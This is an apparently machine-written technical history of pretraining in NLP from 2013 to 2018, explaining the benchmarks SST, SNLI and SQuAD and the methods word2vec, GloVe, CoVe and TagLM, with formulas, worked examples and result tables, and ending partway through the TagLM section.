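# Pretraining gains in language understanding before BERT: word vectors, CoVe, ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT, 2013–2018

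## The tasks, the networks and the question

Pretraining means training a model on a large general corpus or task before training it on labelled data for a specific task. Researchers in natural language processing came to depend on it between 2013 and 2018. They first pretrained only word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words, then networks that compute a word's vector from the whole sentence, and finally almost the entire system. In October 2018, a Google group released BERT, a pretrained network that raised the score on GLUE, an average over nine English language-understanding tasks, from 72.8 to 80.5 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). How much of the progress since 2013 came from BERT, and how much from the earlier steps?

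OpenAI's GPT, which had reached 72.8 in June 2018, was already a pretrained network. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Wang, Singh and colleagues published the GLUE benchmark, in *GLUE* (2018), only that April, so it is little help in measuring earlier progress. That requires older tests, and three cover most of the period: a sentiment test from 2013, an entailment test from 2015 and a reading comprehension test from 2016.

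### Three tasks and their metrics

The sentiment test is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). It holds 11,855 sentences from film reviews, and human judges rated each sentence and the phrases within it. For example, the correct label for "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor" is negative. A program that only counts favourable words would mislabel this sentence, because "cleverness", "wit" and "intelligent" are all favourable but "doesn't" negates them.

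SST comes in two versions. SST-5 has five labels, from very negative to very positive. SST-2 has only positive and negative, and leaves out the neutral sentences. Both use accuracy, the percentage of test sentences labeled correctly, but their scores are not comparable. A score just under 55% was a record on SST-5 in early 2018 but would be barely better than guessing on SST-2.

An entailment item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system has to decide how the hypothesis relates to the premise. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photo without the photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the labels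 entailment, neutral and contradiction. For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", so the label is entailment. If the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, "The man is sleeping" is a contradiction.

The metric is again accuracy, with the correct label decided by majority vote. Four more annotators judged each test pair, and the label chosen by at least three of the five people involved became the "gold" label. About 2% of the pairs in this check had no such majority and were excluded. Individual judgements matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, so a system with an accuracy near 90% agrees with the majority about as often as a single person does.

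The reading comprehension test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). It has 107,785 questions on passages from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a stretch of words in the passage. One passage describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity", so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A reader has to find the sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause rather than a place.

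SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the system's answer has two. Precision, the share of returned words that are in the reference, is 2/2. Recall, the share of reference words that the system found, is 2/4. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. Exact match gives zero. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. People lose points in the same way. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of the others, they got 77.0% exact match and 86.8 F1, and most of the disagreement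 was over inessential words.

### What the networks do

A neural network transforms numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs are close to the right answers. Because a network can't process words directly, its first layer replaces each word with its vector, a list of numbers. Two sets of pretrained word vectors were widely used. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) trained the word2vec vectors to predict nearby words. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fitted its vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. In both sets, a word has the same vector in every sentence.

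The next layers add context. For most of the period they were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM processes the sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers called the hidden state. Gates control how much of the old state is kept at each update. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their states at each word, so the output for each word can depend on the whole sentence. At "care" in the film review, the left-to-right state reflects "doesn't", and the right-to-left state reflects "cleverness" and "wit".

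*Deep Learning for Physicists*, a 2026 tutorial, describes two drawbacks of recurrence. Information from distant words fades, and computation is slow because each word's state depends on the previous word's, so the states can't be computed in parallel.

Attention began as a remedy for the first problem, because it lets a network draw directly on any position in the text. The network scores every position for its relevance to the current step, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three words, the result is mostly the first word's vector. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks, as the survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) recounts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then removed the recurrence. Its transformer,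 built for translation, uses attention to compare each position with the others and adds a position vector to supply the word order. The network can process all the words of a training text at the same time, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from 400 for 20 words to 1,600 for 40.

BiLSTMs and transformers are kinds of network. A language model, by contrast, is defined by its training task, and either kind of network can serve as one. The usual language model predicts each word from the words before it, so that the probability of a text $t_1, \dots, t_N$ is a product of predictions:

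$$p(t_1, \dots, t_N) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and the supply of training material is nearly unlimited. Predicting the next word also takes much of the knowledge that other language tasks need. To give "gravity" a high probability after "precipitation falls under", for example, a model needs some grammar and some knowledge of the weather. A backward language model works from right to left, predicting each word from the words that follow it. BERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides.

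### Frozen features and fine-tuning

A network usually starts training with random weights. Initialising it with pretrained weights means starting instead with weights copied from earlier training. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, first trained an LSTM on unlabelled text for roughly 500,000 steps, either as a language model or to reproduce its own input. They then copied the word vectors and the LSTM's weights into a new network, where only the layers near the output started with random weights, and trained that network to classify documents.

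Word vectors transfer much less knowledge. As Howard and Ruder pointed out in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), they initialise only the first layer. Every layer above it starts with random weights, so the network must learn how words combine entirely from the labelled examples.

A pretrained network can pass on more than its first layer in two ways, as frozen features or through fine-tuning. With frozen features, the pretrained weights stay fixed, and the network's outputs for each sentence go into a task-specific network trained from scratch. *Learned in Translation* (McCann, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) took its features, called CoVe, from the part of a translation system that reads the source sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) took its ELMo vectors from a forward and a backward language model.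 In fine-tuning, the pretrained weights keep changing during training on the labelled task. GPT, BERT and Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT all use fine-tuning, and GPT adds little more than one new output layer per task.

A research group can compute frozen features once and then run many experiments on them with little compute. Fine-tuning leaves few weights to learn from scratch, but if it is too aggressive it can erase what the model learned in pretraining, which Howard and Ruder call catastrophic forgetting. The choice between the two methods does not always affect the score much. Devlin and colleagues tried both with the smaller version of BERT on a test of finding names in news text. Fine-tuning scored 96.4 F1 on the development data, and the best frozen features, with a BiLSTM on top, scored 96.1.

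### How to measure a gain

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains, because a point is harder to get when few errors remain. Relative error reduction is the share of the remaining errors that an improvement removes. Peters and colleagues added ELMo to a question-answering network and raised its F1 on SQuAD from 81.1 to 85.8. This was a gain of 4.7 out of a possible 18.9 points, so ELMo removed 24.9% of the errors. (The word "errors" is a little loose for F1, because some of the missing points come from partly right answers.) On SST-5, ELMo raised accuracy from 51.4% to 54.7%, a somewhat smaller gain of 3.3 points, but this removed only 6.8% of the errors.

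The other simple measure, the share of the gap closed, uses the human score in place of a perfect one. Devlin and colleagues list human performance on SQuAD as 91.2 F1, which makes the gap before ELMo 10.1 points. ELMo closed 4.7 of those points, or 47%. The result depends heavily on the human score. With the 86.8 that Rajpurkar and colleagues first published, the share rises to 82%. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, used a different method and put human F1 on SQuAD at only 80.7, which leaves no gap to close. Relative error reduction is safer because it doesn't depend on the human score, although it treats a perfect score as attainable, which it isn't on items with disputed answers. Finer measures use the rate of gain over time or the log-odds of a correct answer.

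The size of a gain also depends on which two scores are compared. A same-network comparison changes only the pretrained input. In such a comparison, ELMo added 4.7 points on SQuAD. A record series lists the best published scores by date, whatever caused each rise. The best single system on SQuAD before ELMo scored 84.4, and ELMo raised that record by 1.4 points. The two figures differ because Peters and colleagues added ELMo to a network that scored 3.3 points below the record.

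Record scores can also rise for reasons other than pretraining. In June 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported the first SQuAD score, 51.0 F1, from a statistical model with hand-designed features. By November the best published system had reached 77.8. Researchers had meanwhile switched to neural networks and kept improving their design, so the rise of almost 27 points doesn't measure the effect of pretraining. BERT's 7.7-point gain on GLUE is also a difference between successive records, and BERT differed from GPT in its training task, its training text and the size of its largest version.

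Same-network comparisons are the better evidence of what pretraining contributed, but each gain holds for one particular network. Peters and colleagues compared their 4.7-point gain on SQuAD with the 1.8 points that CoVe had added, but CoVe had been used in a different network with a different starting score. Gains from successive methods therefore can't simply be added together. Fine-tuned models need a slightly different test because the pretrained part is nearly the whole system. The closest equivalent is to train the same network twice, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones.

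### The methods by date

The dates below are those of the papers. ELMo's SQuAD result dates from November 2017, before the ELMo paper. The transformer is a type of network, not a pretraining method, but GPT and BERT both depend on it.

| Date | Method | Source | Training task | Use in the labelled task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | word2vec (skip-gram with negative sampling) | Mikolov and colleagues | Predict nearby words | Word vectors in the first layer |
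| October 2014 | GloVe | Pennington and colleagues | Fit counts of neighbouring words | Word vectors in the first layer |
| November 2015 | Pretrained LSTM | Dai and Le | Predict the next word, or reproduce the input | Fine-tuning |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Vaswani and colleagues | Translation | None (network design only) |
| August 2017 | CoVe | McCann and colleagues | Translation | Frozen features |
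| January 2018 | ULMFiT | Howard and Ruder | Predict the next word | Fine-tuning |
| February 2018 | ELMo | Peters and colleagues | Predict the next and the previous word | Frozen features |
| June 2018 | GPT | Radford and colleagues | Predict the next word | Fine-tuning |
| October 2018 | BERT | Devlin and colleagues | Recover hidden words; judge whether two passages are consecutive | Fine-tuning |

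## Word vectors: word2vec and GloVe as the first layer

Researchers were pretraining word vectors before word2vec appeared in 2013. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Ronan Collobert, Jason Weston and colleagues trained vectors on the English Wikipedia and used them to initialise the first layer of their networks. In *Word representations* (2010), Turian, Ratinov and Bengio added pretrained word representations as features to existing systems for finding names and splitting sentences into phrases. All three kinds of representation they tried raised accuracy, although the systems were already close to the state of the art.

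In 2013, word vectors mainly became faster to train, which made it practical to use more text. Mikolov and colleagues list a training time of two months for Collobert's vectors and one day for a large set of their own, which they trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much text as was usual before. The improvement was most visible for rare words. The nearest neighbours of "Redmond", where Microsoft has its headquarters, are other American towns in Collobert's vectors ("Conyers", "Lubbock" and "Keene") but include "Microsoft" in the new ones.

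*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec's two training tasks. Skip-gram predicts the nearby words from a given word, while continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) predicts a word from its neighbours.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

Skip-gram goes through a corpus of $T$ words and, at each word $w_t$, tries to predict the words up to $c$ positions away on either side. At each distance $d$ there is one such word on the left and one on the right. Training maximises the average log probability of these predictions:

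$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d=1}^{c}\Bigl[\log p(w_{t-d}\mid w_t)+\log p(w_{t+d}\mid w_t)\Bigr]$$

Each word has two vectors, an input vector $v$ for when it is the centre word and an output vector $v'$ for when it is a neighbour. A pair is more likely when the dot product of the centre word's $v$ and the neighbour's $v'$, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is higher. To turn dot products into probabilities, the model would have to compute one for every word in the vocabulary, which can contain millions of words.

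Negative sampling replaces the prediction with a yes-or-no question: does this pair come from the text, or did the algorithm make it up? For each real pair of a centre word $w_I$ and a neighbour $w_O$, the algorithm draws $k$ random words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and maximises

$$\log \sigma\left({v'_{w_O}}^{\top} v_{w_I}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \sigma\left(-{v'_{w_i}}^{\top} v_{w_I}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a dot product into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the pair is real. The first term grows as the real pair's probability rises, and the sum grows as the made-up pairs' probabilities fall. On large corpora, two to five random words per real pair are enough.

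Suppose the vectors have only two entries and the text contains "soccer game". The input vector of "soccer" is (1, 0) and the output vector of "game" is (0.5, 1). The algorithm draws one random word, "tax", with output vector (1, −1). The dot products are 0.5 for the real pair and 1 for the made-up one, which gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.73. The model therefore rates "soccer tax" as the likelier pair. Training moves "soccer" towards "game" in proportion to the error on the real pair, 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and away from "tax" in proportion to 0.73:

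$$0.38\times(0.5,\,1)-0.73\times(1,\,-1)=(-0.54,\;1.11)$$

Adding half of this to the vector for "soccer" gives (0.73, 0.55). The probabilities are now 0.71 for "soccer game" and 0.54 for "soccer tax". In real training, the output vectors also move, and the vectors typically have 300 entries. "Football" also occurs near "game", so its vector moves in a similar direction, and the two words' vectors end up close together without any labelled data.

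Two adjustments deal with very common words. The algorithm draws random words in proportion to their frequency to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another comes up only 8 times as often. It also skips each occurrence of a frequent word with probability $1-\sqrt{t/f}$, where $f$ is the word's share of the corpus and $t$ is about $10^{-5}$. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses 97% of its occurrences. Little is lost, because a word like "the" occurs near almost everything. In one of Mikolov and colleagues' comparisons, skipping cut the training time from 38 to 14 minutes and left accuracy on word analogies at about 60%. (An analogy question asks, for example, what is to France as Berlin is to Germany. The answer is the word closest to "Berlin" − "Germany" + "France".)

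### GloVe

Skip-gram processes the same word pairs repeatedly as it goes through the corpus, while GloVe first counts all the pairs and then fits vectors to the counts. Let $X_{ij}$ be the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, with distant pairs counting for less. Dividing $X_{ij}$ by its sum over all $j$ gives $P(j\mid i)$, the probability of finding $j$ near $i$.

Pennington and colleagues start from the observation that ratios of these probabilities carry meaning. In their corpus, "solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio is 0.085. It is close to 1 both for "water", which goes with both words, and for "fashion", which goes with neither. A useful pair of vectors for "ice" and "steam" should therefore differ in a way that reproduces these ratios. If $w$ denotes a word's vector and $\tilde w$ its separate vector as a context word, the requirement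 is

$$(w_{\text{ice}}-w_{\text{steam}})^{\top}\tilde w_k=\log\frac{P(k\mid \text{ice})}{P(k\mid \text{steam})}$$

The right-hand side is 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas" and almost 0 for "fashion". The equation holds if the dot product for each single pair equals the logarithm of its probability. Since $\log P(k\mid i)$ is $\log X_{ik}$ minus a term that depends only on word $i$, a constant $b_i$ for each word can absorb that term, and a second constant $\tilde b_k$ keeps the two roles symmetrical. Exact equality is impossible for all pairs at once, so GloVe minimises the weighted squared error over a vocabulary of $V$ words:

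$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The weight $f(x)$ is $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 for all other counts. Suppose "ice" and "solid" have a count of 50, whose logarithm is 3.91, while the dot product of their current vectors plus the constants is 3. The squared error is 0.83, the weight is 0.59 and the contribution to $J$ is 0.49. Rare pairs are mostly noise, so a pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of only 0.03. Pairs that never occur get zero weight, so the algorithm can skip them.

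Word2vec and GloVe are more similar than they look. Pennington and colleagues show that skip-gram's original objective, without negative sampling, can also be written as a sum over the counts $X_{ij}$, with a different measure of error. On finding names in news text, GloVe vectors scored 88.3 F1 and CBOW vectors trained on the same corpus scored 88.2.

### Fixed and updated vectors

The first layer is a table with one row per word. Without pretraining, its entries start as random numbers that the network must adjust during training on the labelled task. The two-label sentiment data have a vocabulary of 16,185 words, so a table with 300 numbers per word has 4.9 million entries to learn from sentences that contain only about 180,000 words in total.

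A researcher copies pretrained word2vec or GloVe vectors into the model's embedding table and either keeps them fixed or lets training update them. Words without a pretrained vector usually get a random one. Some reading comprehension systems update only the vectors for key question words such as "what", "how" and "many", according to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension Systems* (2020).

Fixed vectors work badly when too many of a dataset's words have no pretrained vector. *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016) describes a dataset for which word2vec lacked almost half the vocabulary. Those words kept random vectors throughout training, and the model with fixed vectors did badly. Updating the vectors during training has a weakness too, because it changes only the vectors of words in the labelled training data. A synonym of one of those words that appears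 only in the test data keeps its pretrained vector.

### Random against pretrained vectors in the same network

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) provides the cleanest test of pretrained word vectors, using a small convolutional network. The network has 300 filters, each covering three, four or five neighbouring words. Each filter computes a number at every position in the sentence, the network keeps the filter's highest number, and a final layer predicts the label from the 300 results. Kim trained one version with random vectors that were updated during training, one with fixed word2vec vectors (CBOW), and one with word2vec vectors that were also updated. The first and third versions differ only in the starting values of their vectors.

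Tai, Socher and Manning (2015) ran the same kind of test with GloVe in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. Their Tree-LSTM combines words by following the sentence's grammatical structure instead of going from left to right. McCann and colleagues compared random vectors with fixed GloVe vectors as a baseline for CoVe, using BiLSTM networks with attention. The last column of the table gives the relative reduction in error when fixed pretrained vectors replace random ones.

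| Source | Task | Random | Pretrained, fixed | Pretrained, updated | Errors removed by fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | SST-2 | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 24% |
| Kim | SST-5 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 1% |
| Tai and colleagues | SST-2 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 31% |
| Tai and colleagues | SST-5 | 43.9 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 10% |
| McCann and colleagues | SST-2 | 84.2 | 88.4 | – | 27% |
| McCann and colleagues | SST-5 | 48.6 | 53.5 | – | 10% |
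| McCann and colleagues | SNLI | 82.3 | 87.7 | – | 31% |
| McCann and colleagues | SQuAD (F1) | 65.4 | 76.0 | – | 31% |

On SST-2, pretrained vectors removed roughly a quarter to a third of the errors in three quite different networks. But on SST-5, fixed vectors improved Kim's network by only half a point. That gain could be chance, since scores from repeated runs of the Tree-LSTM on SST-5 had a standard deviation of about half a point. Kim's network clearly benefited on SST-5 only when training updated the vectors.

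Kim's lists of nearest neighbours suggest why updating helps with sentiment. In the original word2vec vectors, the closest word to "bad" is "good". The two words express opposite sentiments, but word2vec learns only from context, and both fit the same contexts ("a good film", "a bad film"). After updating on SST-2, the closest word to "bad" is "terrible" and the closest to "good" is "nice". The fragment "n't" moves from meaningless neighbours such as "os" to "not" and "never". Updating is less useful where the task depends on general similarity. Tai and colleagues also trained their network to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and updating GloVe brought no significant improvement on that task.

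McCann and colleagues' figures need some caution because they are validation scores, and because the researchers specify that GloVe stayed fixed but not whether training updated the random vectors. If the random vectors stayed fixed too, they were at a greater disadvantage than in Kim's comparison, where training updated them. Arora, May and colleagues (2020) provide a rough idea of the difference in *Contextual Embeddings*, where they used Kim's network design with every vector fixed. Random vectors reached 80.4% on the SST-2 validation data, about two points below Kim's updated ones on the test data.

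### Rare words and the amount of labelled data

A model trained only on labelled data can learn a word's meaning only from the examples that contain it. If "dreadful" never occurs in a sentiment classifier's training reviews, a random vector for it carries no information about its meaning at test time. Its GloVe vector, however, is close to those of "terrible" and "awful", so a network that has learned to treat those words as negative will probably treat "dreadful" the same way. Pretrained vectors should therefore help most with words that are rare or absent in the labelled data.

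Arora and colleagues checked this indirectly, by comparing against BERT. They split the validation data of seven tasks in half by how often the words had occurred in training. In the half with more unseen words, BERT's lead over random vectors was larger on all seven tasks, but its lead over GloVe was larger on only two. GloVe evidently provides most of what pretraining can offer for an unseen word. Qi, Sachan and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern more directly in translation, where pretrained vectors improved the output for words of every frequency, but most for rare ones (*When and Why are Pre-trained Word Embeddings Useful for Neural Machine Translation?*).

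Words missing from the training data are a particular problem in reading comprehension, because answers are often names. In the Children's Book Test, a set of questions on children's stories, about 20% of the test answers never occur in the training data. A common practice at the time was to give all infrequent words the same "unknown" vector, which made such answers indistinguishable. *A Comparative Study of Word Embeddings for Reading Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared this with using each new word's GloVe vector if it had one and a distinct random vector if it didn't. The best and worst settings were 11 points apart on the Children's Book Test, and 3 points apart on a news dataset where only 1.5% of the answers were new. Part of the 11-point gap doesn't come from pretraining, since even a random vector helps if it is unique to the word.

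As labelled data grow, most words occur often enough for the network to learn their vectors directly. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a simple statistical model. Each word has an unknown true score, and the pretrained vectors supply a prior expectation that similar words have similar scores, in the form of a covariance matrix $K$. After $m$ noisy observations of every word, with noise variance $s^2$, the best estimate of the scores is

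$$\hat y = K\left(K+\frac{s^2}{m}I\right)^{-1}a$$

where $a$ lists the average observed score of each word and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a single word with prior variance 1 and noise variance 4, the factor in front of the observed average is $1/(1+4/m)$. It is 0.2 after one observation and 0.96 after 100. The estimate ends up at the observed average whatever $K$ was, so a prior based on random vectors does just as well in the long run. The model assumes that every word gets many observations. In real text some words remain rare however large the dataset is, so the benefit can linger for them.

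Experiments in translation support this. In *An Exploration of Word Embedding Initialization in Deep-Learning Tasks*, Kocmi and Bojar (2017) trained an English–Czech system on 25 million sentence pairs. The system scored 12.37 BLEU (a 0–100 measure of overlap with human translations) with word2vec vectors and 11.88 with the best random initialisation. The pretrained vectors did speed up training, with the system reaching 10 BLEU after 6.9 million examples, compared with at least 9.2 million for ordinary random vectors. Ding and Duh (2018), in *How Do Source-side Monolingual Word Embeddings Impact Neural Machine Translation?*, likewise found that pretrained vectors helped most when translated text was scarce.

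The gain can also be small with very little data, because the network has to learn the rest of the task before good word vectors are of much use. In Qi and colleagues' system for translating Galician into English, which had 10,017 training sentence pairs, pretrained vectors for the Galician words raised the score from 2.2 to 13.2 BLEU. With 4,509 pairs for Belarusian, the score rose only from 1.6 to 2.5.

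The gain from GloVe also depends on what a task requires the network to know about words, not just on dataset size. SNLI has 550,000 training examples, far more than the other tasks in McCann and colleagues' comparison, yet GloVe removed 31% of the errors there. On IMDb, a set of film reviews with 22,500 training examples, it removed 23%.

### What one vector per word cannot express

A word has the same vector in every sentence, so that vector has to cover all the word's uses. "Washington" appears as a person, a place and an organisation in a standard dataset for finding names. Its single vector mixes all three, and the layers above must use the context to determine which one applies.

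The vectors also contain no information about how words combine. The word "cleverness" has the same vector in the review sentence "This film doesn't care about cleverness" as it would in a sentence of praise. Averaging a sentence's word vectors discards word order, so "cats climb trees" and "trees climb cats" (an example from Tai and colleagues) get the same result. Some phrases, such as the airline name "Air Canada", have meanings that can't be predicted from their words. Mikolov and colleagues handled such cases by joining frequent phrases into single units before training, but this works only for fixed expressions.

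This limitation shows up in Arora and colleagues' results, where BERT's lead over GloVe was larger on ambiguous words or structurally complex sentences in 11 of 14 comparisons. They also used a diagnostic set of entailment pairs with a category for sentence structure, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.33 in this category, while GloVe and random vectors both scored 0.20, so pretraining the word vectors gave no benefit in this test.

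### Was this the largest step before 2018?

In comparisons that used the same network, pretrained word vectors probably brought a larger gain than the contextual vectors that came later. On all seven datasets that McCann and colleagues tried, replacing random vectors with GloVe raised the score more than then adding CoVe did. On SNLI, GloVe added 5.4 points and CoVe another 0.2. In late 2017, ELMo removed 25% of the F1 errors on SQuAD, compared with GloVe's 31%, although the networks and starting scores were different.

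But a network with random vectors was rarely the best alternative to one with word2vec. Kim's table of results includes a much simpler system from 2012, a linear classifier that uses counts of words and word pairs. On a set of film-review sentences, it scored 79.4%, while Kim's network scored 76.1% with random vectors and 81.5% with updated word2vec. The network with updated word2vec was therefore 5.4 points better than the same network with random vectors, but only 2.1 points better than the linear classifier. On telling subjective from objective sentences, the best word-count systems scored 93.6% and the network with updated word2vec 93.4%. On classifying questions, an older system with 60 hand-written rules scored 95.0% and the network 93.6%.

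The gain from word2vec and GloVe is smaller still when measured against earlier pretrained vectors. Pennington and colleagues added several kinds of vectors to a system for finding names that already used hand-designed features. On the standard test set, F1 rose from 85.4 to 87.4 with Collobert and Weston's vectors and to 88.3 with GloVe, so a method published in 2008 gave about two thirds of GloVe's gain. In Kim's sentiment network, the older vectors did far worse than word2vec, though Kim could not tell whether this was due to the training method or to word2vec's much larger corpus.

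After 2014, many systems started with pretrained vectors, and the choice of vectors could matter more than the design of the network. Dhingra and colleagues tested two reading comprehension networks with vectors from different corpora. The right vectors added 3 to 6 points over random ones, while word2vec vectors trained on a small set of children's books did worse than random ones. Which network looked better depended on the vectors each used. Some record scores that researchers credited to new network designs in these years may therefore have come from better vectors.

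## Contextual word vectors: CoVe and ELMo

GloVe gives "play" a single vector, which mostly reflects sport and games. Peters and colleagues list its nearest neighbours, which include "players", "football" and "multiplayer" but no word specific to the theatre. Before 2017, a network usually had to learn the theatrical sense in "a Broadway play" from the labelled data alone. With contextual vectors, part of this learning happens in pretraining, and the task-specific network receives a different vector for "play" in each sentence.

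CoVe's network was trained on translation and ELMo's on language modelling. ELMo brought larger gains, but it also used more training text, a bigger network and a different kind of input, so the gains alone don't prove that language modelling is the better training task.

### CoVe: features from a translation system

McCann and colleagues took their idea from computer vision, where researchers often started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They wanted a language task with similarly plentiful data and chose English–German translation. A translator has to keep the meaning of the whole sentence, and the right word often depends on context. For example, the German for "play" is "Theaterstück" when it means a Broadway show and "Spielzug" when it means a play in baseball.

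The translation system has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the German one. The encoder is a two-layer BiLSTM that receives a fixed GloVe vector for each English word and outputs 600 numbers per word, 300 from each direction. Before producing each German word, the decoder uses attention to take a weighted sum of these outputs. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to raise the probability the decoder gives to the correct German word, so the encoder gradually learns to produce outputs that help the decoder translate.

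After training, McCann and colleagues discard the decoder and freeze the encoder, which they call the MT-LSTM. Its outputs for an English sentence $w$ are the contextual vectors:

$$\text{CoVe}(w)=\text{MT-LSTM}(\text{GloVe}(w))$$

The task-specific network then receives both kinds of vector, joined end to end:

$$\tilde w=[\text{GloVe}(w);\,\text{CoVe}(w)]$$

Each word now has 900 numbers instead of 300, and the labelled task needs no German text. The task-specific network was a BiLSTM network with attention for classification and an existing question-answering network for SQuAD.

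The table shows scores on validation data. The three versions of CoVe have encoders trained on translation corpora of different sizes and kinds. The TREC task is to sort questions into 6 or 50 classes by the type of answer they need. The last two columns add character vectors, which represent short sequences of letters within a word.

| Dataset | GloVe | + CoVe (30,000 pairs) | + CoVe (210,000 pairs) | + CoVe (7 million pairs) | GloVe + characters | GloVe + characters + CoVe (7 million) |
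|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| SST-5 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 54.5 | 52.2 | 55.2 |
| IMDb | 91.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| TREC-6 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 |
| TREC-50 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| SNLI | 87.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 76.0 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 79.9 |

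With the largest corpus, CoVe removed 23% of the errors made with GloVe on SST-2 and 15% on SQuAD, but only 2% on SNLI. The gain on SNLI may be small because its training set is large enough for a network to learn a good deal about context without CoVe. Training set size can't be the whole explanation, because CoVe also removed only 2% of the errors on SST-5, which has about a sixth as many examples as SNLI.

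The amount of translated text mattered a lot. The smallest corpus consists of image captions, the middle one of TED talks, and the largest of web pages, news and European Union documents. With the captions, CoVe did worse than GloVe alone on three of the seven datasets, including SNLI, even though its premises are also photo captions. On SQuAD, 2.4 of the 3.5 points gained came from increasing the corpus from 210,000 sentence pairs to 7 million. The larger corpora were also more varied, so size may not be the only cause.

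On two datasets, CoVe added less when the model already used character vectors. Its gain fell from 3.5 points to 1.8 on SQuAD and from 2.7 to 1.1 on SST-2. The two kinds of vector plausibly carry some of the same information, because an ending like "-ly" and the neighbouring words both give clues to a word's grammatical role. But on four of the other five datasets, CoVe added slightly more with character vectors than without them. It added much more on the fifth, SST-5, where character vectors alone had lowered the score.

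McCann and colleagues also tried replacing CoVe with skip-thought vectors, which come from a network trained to predict neighbouring sentences and represent each sentence as a single list of 4,800 numbers. Adding skip-thought vectors to GloVe and character vectors gave 88.7% on SST-2 and 86.0% on SNLI, lower than the 90.1% and 87.7% from GloVe and character vectors alone. Adding CoVe instead gave 91.2% and 88.1%. CoVe provides one vector per word, which fits more easily into networks that already expect a sequence of word vectors.

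### TagLM: a frozen language model

A language model can also supply contextual vectors, and training one requires no translated text. Peters, Ammar and colleagues showed this in *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models* (May 2017), three months before CoVe. Their system, TagLM, labels each word in a sentence. They tested it on finding names in news text and on chunking, or splitting sentences into short phrases.

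Peters et al. (2017) trained a forward and a backward language model separately on the Billion Word Benchmark, a news corpus of about 800 million words, and froze both. For each word, they joined the top-layer outputs of the two models into one vector and passed it to a recurrent tagging network. This worked best when the vectors entered after the tagger's first recurrent layer instead of at its input.

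TagLM raised F1 on names from 90.87 to 91.93 and on chunking from 95.00 to 96.37, which removed 12% and 27% of the errors. Both scores were records. Several further experiments on the names task help to explain the gain:

| Change to the system | F1 on names |
|---|---|
| No language model | 90.87 |
| Forward and backward models trained only on the task's own text | 90.79 |
| Large forward model only | 91.66 |
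| Large forward model and smaller backward model (TagLM) | 91.93 |
| Language models kept, tagger's own recurrent layers removed | 88.17 |

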